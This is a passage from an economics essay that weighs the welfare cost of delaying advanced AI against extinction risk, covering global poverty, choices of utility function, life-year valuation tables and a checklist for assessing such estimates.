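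Past technologies reached poor countries late. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) gives a lag of about 80 years for the steam engine, 40 for electricity and 20 for computers and the internet. Per person, Britain was about four times as rich as India when the Industrial Revolution began and ten times as rich by the end of the twentieth century. Stevenson points out that even in Britain, output per head rose between 1760 and 1840 while real wages barely moved, so that many people's working lives ended before they saw any gain.

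AI has spread faster. Within six months of ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, half of its traffic came from middle-income countries. But by April 2025, nearly 25 percent of internet users in high-income countries had adopted it, compared with 0.7 percent in low-income countries, where many people have no internet access. In Sub-Saharan Africa, nearly a third of rural schools lack reliable electricity.

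Where people in poor countries do use AI, some results are impressive. In Ghana, a mathematics tutor that works by text message produced nearly a year's learning for as little as $5 a pupil. In the Indian state of Telangana, AI weather forecasts saved some small farmers up to $560, more than half a year's consumption for someone in extreme poverty. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) estimates that AI could noticeably raise productivity in 16.2 percent of jobs in developing economies, close to the 18.7 percent in rich ones. These are pilots and projections, and the World Bank concedes that firm evidence of faster growth or better services at scale is hard to find.

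Most of these tools are small or already exist, and some run offline on cheap hardware. A pause on only the most capable new models would leave them available and delay only the benefits that the poor could not get from existing AI. For the next few years, shortages of electricity and local-language data will probably limit what the poor gain from AI more than the lack of more capable models will.

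A long lag also makes the delay count for less if people discount the future. Suppose the poor would make their leap 40 years after everyone else, as happened with electricity. With 3 percent time preference and γ = 2, their part of the average loss falls from 2.0 years of consumption to 0.6, even before allowing for ordinary growth in the meantime.

### Sharing instead of speed

The poor could also become much better off without a leap to abundance. In the example, raising the poorest tenth from $2,000 to $40,000 would cost the other nine tenths about 11 percent of their consumption. With γ = 2, the poor would gain 19 units each, or 1.9 averaged over the population, which is two thirds of the gain from a year of universal abundance. Subtracting the others' loss leaves 62 percent. The net figure is 97 percent with γ = 3 but only 4 percent with log utility. Redistribution therefore substitutes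 best for reaching abundance sooner at the same values of γ for which the poor's loss makes up most of the loss from delay.

If the world shared its income equally, the welfare loss from a year's delay would equal about 1.1 years of consumption with γ = 2. This is the same as for a single average consumer, because using average consumption implicitly assumes that income is already shared equally.

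Ending extreme poverty would take far less sharing than that. According to World Bank figures, people below the $3.00-a-day line fall short of it by $1.05 a day on average. Closing that gap would take about half a percent of world consumption if every dollar reached the right person, though in practice some would not. With γ = 2, raising the extreme poor to the line would give them about a third of the welfare gain they could get from unlimited consumption.

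One view is that the poor need redistribution rather than faster AI progress. Transfers can start now and carry no risk of extinction. A government that wanted to slow AI for safety could increase aid to compensate the people who lose most from the delay. The people urging haste could relieve much of this poverty themselves, which makes it an odd reason for haste.

The opposing view is that sharing on this scale does not happen. Half a percent of world consumption is not a large sum, yet 811 million people remain in extreme poverty. The number was around 2.3 billion in 1990, and the World Bank's *Poverty* attributes the fall largely to broad-based economic growth in East and South Asia. Whatever the rich ought to do, if the transfers don't come, delaying abundance by a year leaves the extreme poor living on $1.95 a day for another year.

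The second view is the more realistic forecast, but it also gives reason to doubt that people will share abundance. Someone who wants speed for the sake of the poor has to believe that the rich will not give up half a percent now and that the gains from AI will reach the poor later. Both can be true if sharing becomes cheap enough. After a hundredfold leap, lifting the poorest tenth to $40,000 would cost everyone else about 0.1 percent of their consumption instead of 11 percent. Chen similarly argues that explosive growth would make even very wasteful government transfers effective. This hope is reasonable, but it depends on politics as much as on economics, and the poorest people mostly live in countries that would not be taxing the owners of AI.

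### A formula that puts billions of lives below zero

None of the losses above depend on ū, the constant that sets how good it is to be alive, but ū matters when a calculation about extinction or years of life includes the poor. With Jones's value for ū and γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, which reaches zero at about $5,700 a year. With γ = 3, it reaches zero at about $11,100. Below those levels, the formula implies that being alive is worse than being dead.

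All 3.7 billion people who live on less than $8.30 a day, or about $3,000 a year, fall below the line for γ = 2. The average person falls below the line for γ = 3. With γ = 2, a year of life at $1.95 a day scores −49, and offsetting it would take more than eight years of an average American's life.

This distorts the trade-off between growth and risk. In the two-group example with γ = 2, average utility today is 4.1 instead of 6. If consumption would otherwise never grow, the acceptable risk of extinction in return for infinite consumption rises from about 14 percent to 41 percent. With γ = 3, average utility is −14, so by the formula, extinction would be better than the world as it is.

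The formula's negative values for life at low consumption are not credible. The estimate that a year of life is worth six years of consumption comes from Americans' choices, so it is not evidence of how good life is in Malawi. Jones's own graph of the value of life covers only consumption between half and twice the US average. Its caption credits the economist Sherwin Rosen with a reason why a year of life may never be worth less than a year's consumption, which is that people would give up that consumption to stay alive because they would lose it by dying anyway. With γ = 2, the formula's value falls below that minimum when consumption drops below about $11,400, well above the level at which the value turns negative.

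The table compares the original formula with three repairs, using γ = 2 above $40,000 in every row. The loss is the average for the two-group example.

| Utility function | Consumption at which utility is zero | Value of an American life-year, in years of consumption | Loss from a year's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $5,700 | 6 | 2.89 |
| Higher ū | $710 | 55 | 2.89 |
| Log utility below $40,000 | $99 | 6 | 1.29 |
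| Value of a dollar capped at 5 times its value at $40,000 | never | 6 | 1.31 |

Raising ū until the average extremely poor person has a utility of zero preserves the high value of their gains. But it also values a year of American life at $2.2 million, almost nine times what people's choices imply, so the whole calculation gives far too much weight to avoiding death. Many of the poorest people would still have a utility below zero.

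Log utility at low incomes fits the surveys of life satisfaction better, and it puts almost everyone above zero, so almost no one's life counts as bad. Its ethical drawback is that a year of life at $1.95 a day counts for about a third of a year of an average American's life. Someone who adds up these utilities would save one average American rather than two of the poorest people.

The last row applies the cap that Acland, writing for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, uses to avoid a "tyranny of the poor". He wants to prevent results like the two-group example with γ = 3, where the poor bear 98 percent of the loss. The cap prevents such results, but in the table it also means that an extra dollar does no more for someone on $2 a day than for someone on $18,000 a year, which ignores the main reason for counting the poor separately.

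These last two repairs also cut the loss from delay by more than half, so a change made only to avoid assigning lives negative value can unintentionally settle the argument about urgency. It is safer for a planner to separate the two questions by giving a year of life the same value whoever lives it and using the utility function only for changes in consumption. The objection is that this overrides people's own priorities, since someone short of food may care more about income, relative to safety, than a rich person does. Still, valuing each life equally seems the better rule when the question is whether humanity survives.

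The charity evaluator GiveWell does something close to this. It sets the value of saving a life separately, based partly on a survey of poor households in Ghana and Kenya, and compares it with the value of doubling someone's consumption for a year. Both GiveWell and the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) have used log utility to value income. This makes a dollar worth 56 times as much to someone on $1.95 a day as to someone on $40,000 a year, which is far above Acland's cap but far below the 3,200 times that γ = 2 implies. Under the funders' weights, the poor bear only 15 percent of the loss from delay in the two-group example.

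### Would the poor accept more risk?

Jones remarks that people in the poorest countries, and people on low incomes in the United States, would be more willing to gamble with their lives for much higher living standards. Under log utility, a year of life for someone living on $2,000 a year is worth three years of their own consumption, compared with six for an average American. In Jones's first model, that person should be willing to start running an AI that brings 10 percent growth if the annual risk of extinction is below 3.3 percent, twice the limit for an average American. With γ = 2, the poor would accept any risk, but only because the formula gives their lives negative value.

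The point resembles Bostrom's view that concern for the worst-off favours an earlier launch, but it is an inference from a model, not a report of what poor people want. The companies and governments that would take the gamble are mostly in rich countries, while the poor would face the same danger of extinction with no guarantee of sharing the gains.

Counting the poor also raises the level of risk needed to justify a delay. With γ = 2 and infinite consumption for the survivors, a one-year delay that removes the whole risk is worthwhile for average Americans if the risk is above 0.28 percent. In the two-group example, with abundance for everyone, the threshold is about 0.8 percent. With γ = 3, it rises from 0.15 percent to about 6 percent. Neither increase comes from lives with negative utility, because ū cancels out of the year's loss and everyone is rich in the future at stake.

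## A complete estimate and how to check it

Years of life are a convenient unit for the whole estimate because part of what people lose by waiting is years of life. We can convert lost consumption to this unit by dividing it by v, the value of a life-year in years of a person's own consumption. With γ = 1.5, delaying a hundredfold leap by one year loses 1.80 years of consumption. If v is 6, that is as bad for each person as losing 0.30 years of life, or about 110 days.

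For someone on average US consumption, the consumption part of the loss is 0.77 life-years with log utility, 0.17 with γ = 2 and 0.08 with γ = 3. If every dollar counted equally (γ = 0), it would be 16.5, but that figure still uses a v of 6, which comes from people's actual choices. Adhami, Bils and colleagues (2025) point out in *Population and Welfare* that v is just 1 if utility is proportional to consumption. With v = 1, the loss would be 99 life-years, and waiting one year for riches would be worse than dying now.

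### Adding the deaths

According to UN data published by Our World in Data, 63 million people died in 2025, or about 0.76 percent of humanity. This matches Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day. If everyone who dies during a year's delay would otherwise have gained 40 years from better medicine, the average loss is 0.76 percent of 40, or 0.30 life-years per person. If each would have gained 1,400 years, the average loss is 10.6 life-years.

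Bostrom's timing model implies a loss of 34 years in the second case because it assumes that 2.5 percent of people die each year. That rate fits an average of 40 remaining years, but it is too high for the coming year because the world's median age is not much above 30. The actual number of deaths is a better input for a one-year delay.

The table adds the two parts. The second row assumes that medicine could prevent only a tenth of the deaths.

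| What each person who dies would have gained | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.5 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 40 years, for a tenth of them | 16.5 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 40 years | 16.8 | 1.07 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| 1,400 years | 27.1 | 11.4 | 10.9 | 10.8 | 10.7 |

With γ = 1.5 and 40 extra years, the two parts are about equal. With 1,400 extra years, γ hardly matters.

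These sums are too low, because the people who die also miss the abundance in which they would have spent those years. If C is the consumption part and H is the part due to deaths, the exact total is

C + H × (1 + C)

This raises the 0.60 in the table to 0.70 and the total for log utility and 1,400 years from 11.4 to 19.5. The table also mixes two populations, because the consumption part describes an average American and the death rate is for the whole world.

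### Treatments that arrive late

Suppose new treatments reach patients ten years after the technology that makes them possible. People who die in those ten years would die with or without a one-year delay. The lives lost to the delay are those of people who die in the eleventh year, when the treatments would otherwise have been available. For someone who cares equally about all years, the loss is about the same as before, although it falls on different people. The loss might be somewhat larger, because UN projections show yearly deaths catching up with births.

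At a 3 percent rate of time preference, the lag lowers the loss by about a quarter. Forty extra years count as 23 at that rate, so the health part of the loss is 0.18 life-years without the lag and 0.13 with it. A life expectancy of 1,400 years counts as only 33, which raises those figures to 0.25 and 0.18. The lag also gives ordinary medicine ten more years to prevent some of the same deaths.

If medicine could prevent only a tenth of deaths, the health part would be a tenth as large, or 0.03 life-years for 40 extra years and 1.1 for 1,400. Some reduction is realistic because accidents and violence would still kill people and treatments would not reach everyone.

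### New products and the poor

The next table shows how accounting for new products and the poorest people changes the consumption part of the estimate, in life-years. The last row uses the example in which a tenth of people live on $2,000 a year and everyone reaches $4 million. It values a year of life the same no matter who lives it.

| Case | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
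| Average American, same products | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Range of products 10% wider | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Range of products twice as wide | 2.30 | 1.57 | 1.33 | 1.17 |
| Poorest tenth included, same products | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 3.41 |

If abundance doubles the range of products, a year's delay loses more than a year of life at every γ in the table. Including the poor makes little difference with log utility but raises the loss about 40-fold with γ = 3.

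The example also understates how poor the poorest are. If the poorest tenth lived on $710 a year, the average income of people in extreme poverty, the figure for γ = 2 would be about 1.1 instead of 0.48.

### How much is a year of life worth?

Jones's v of 6 is based on valuing a life at $10 million, which is now below the official American figure. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) has raised its value from $9.1 million for 2012 to $14.2 million for 2025, to keep up with prices and real incomes. But consumption has risen too, so v is still close to 6. Spreading the department's $13.2 million for 2023 over 40 years gives $330,000 a year, which is 5.9 times that year's average consumption of $56,000. Jones's later paper on safety spending combines the same $56,000 with a value of $10 million, which implies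 a v of 4.5. Adhami and colleagues get 4.87 for 2006.

Both papers also test values 50 percent higher and lower than their own. Doing the same with a v of 6 gives a range of 3 to 9. With γ = 1.5, the consumption part is 0.60 life-years at a v of 3 and 0.20 at a v of 9. The health part doesn't change, because it is already measured in life-years.

In poorer countries, v is probably lower. Adhami and colleagues use log utility to extend the American figure to 101 countries, and find an average v of 2.7 for 2019 and just under 2 for Ethiopia. Under log utility, a hundredfold rise in consumption adds the same utility for everyone, but a year of life at a low income contains less utility. Missing the rise for a year is therefore as bad for an American as losing 0.9 years of their present life, and for an Ethiopian as losing more than 2.3 years of theirs.

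### Which assumption matters most

The central case assumes γ = 1.5, v = 6 and 40 extra years for everyone who dies, which gives a total of 0.60 life-years per person. The 40 years is a generous assumption about medicine, so a fair estimate for an average American, assuming no new products, is between a third and three fifths of a life-year. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Central value | Alternatives | Total in life-years |
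|---|---|---|---|
| Years gained per death | 40 | none; 1,400 | 0.30; 10.9 |
| Range of products | unchanged | twice as wide | 1.88 |
| γ | 1.5 | 3; 1 | 0.39; 1.07 |
| Value of a life-year (v) | 6 | 9; 3 | 0.50; 0.90 |
| Share of deaths that medicine prevents | all | a tenth | 0.33 |
| Poorest tenth | left out | included | 0.72 |
| Time preference | none | 3% | 0.48 |
| Income leap | 100-fold | 10-fold; 1,000-fold | 0.53; 0.63 |

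The total depends most on how many years medicine would add to life, varying by a factor of 36 between no added years and 1,400. A tenfold wider range of products would have a similar effect, raising the total to 11.6, but assuming a tenfold increase is much bolder than assuming a doubling. The added years matter far less to people who discount the future. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the total for 1,400 added years is only 0.55.

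A larger total doesn't necessarily make waiting a worse choice, because people who expect longer lives also have more to lose in a catastrophe. Suppose medicine adds nothing, γ is 1.5 and people have 40 years left. Each of those years in abundance is worth 1.3 of today's, so a successful launch is worth 52 life-years and waiting a year loses 0.30 of them. The wait is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 0.6 percentage points. If everyone could live for 1,400 years, a launch would be worth 1,820 life-years and the wait would lose about 14, which raises the required fall in risk only to about 0.8 points. (Both thresholds count only people now alive and give distant years full weight.)

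### A checklist for other estimates

1. Output reported as welfare. The loss grows in proportion to the leap, so a thousandfold leap costs about ten times as much as a hundredfold one. Be wary, too, of a leap that comes straight from a GDP forecast. In one of Trammell's examples, an economy that invents n kinds of goods grows by 5/n percent a year in the long run, so people are better off in the futures with slower growth.

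2. No stated unit. The author gives a percentage without saying what it is a percentage of, or for how long. Gan does this properly: his 13 percent is a share of the value of five years of AI services, and he reports the risk of catastrophe separately. Anyone who quotes the 13 percent alone has lost the information that gives it meaning.

3. Postponement confused with permanent loss. The length of the delay appears nowhere in the calculation, or a one-year pause costs as much as a ban. A pause could become permanent, and Bostrom describes one way: whenever the launch date arrives, people think "not today", like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. An author who worries about this should give it a probability of its own.

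4. A different γ for costs and benefits. Look for a logarithm in one half of the calculation and γ = 2 in the other. There can be a good reason for two values, such as a separate concern for equality, but the author has to give it.

5. One average consumer. A single income stands for a whole country or the whole world. Redo the sum with the poorest tenth entered separately.

6. A fixed range of goods. The loss levels off as the leap grows, and the author takes this as a fact about human welfare when it may be a fact about the products now on sale. Trammell's horse-owners would have made the same mistake.

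7. Health left out or counted twice. If an author praises future cures but uses no death rate, health is missing from the estimate. If the same cures appear both as extra years of life and as new products or a better quality of life, the author has counted them twice. It is also wrong to blame a pause for every death from its first day, when many of those people would have died before any treatment reached them.

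8. Missing probabilities. The benefits of launching stay the same when the risk of catastrophe rises from 1 to 50 percent. If a launch has a one in five chance of killing everyone, the expected loss from delay is only four fifths of the totals above. The benefits of waiting need a probability as well. Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause could fail: developers might continue in secret, for instance, or chips and algorithms might keep improving until AI advances in a sudden and more dangerous jump. A pause that would lower the risk by one percentage point, but has only an even chance of working and otherwise changes nothing, is worth half a point.
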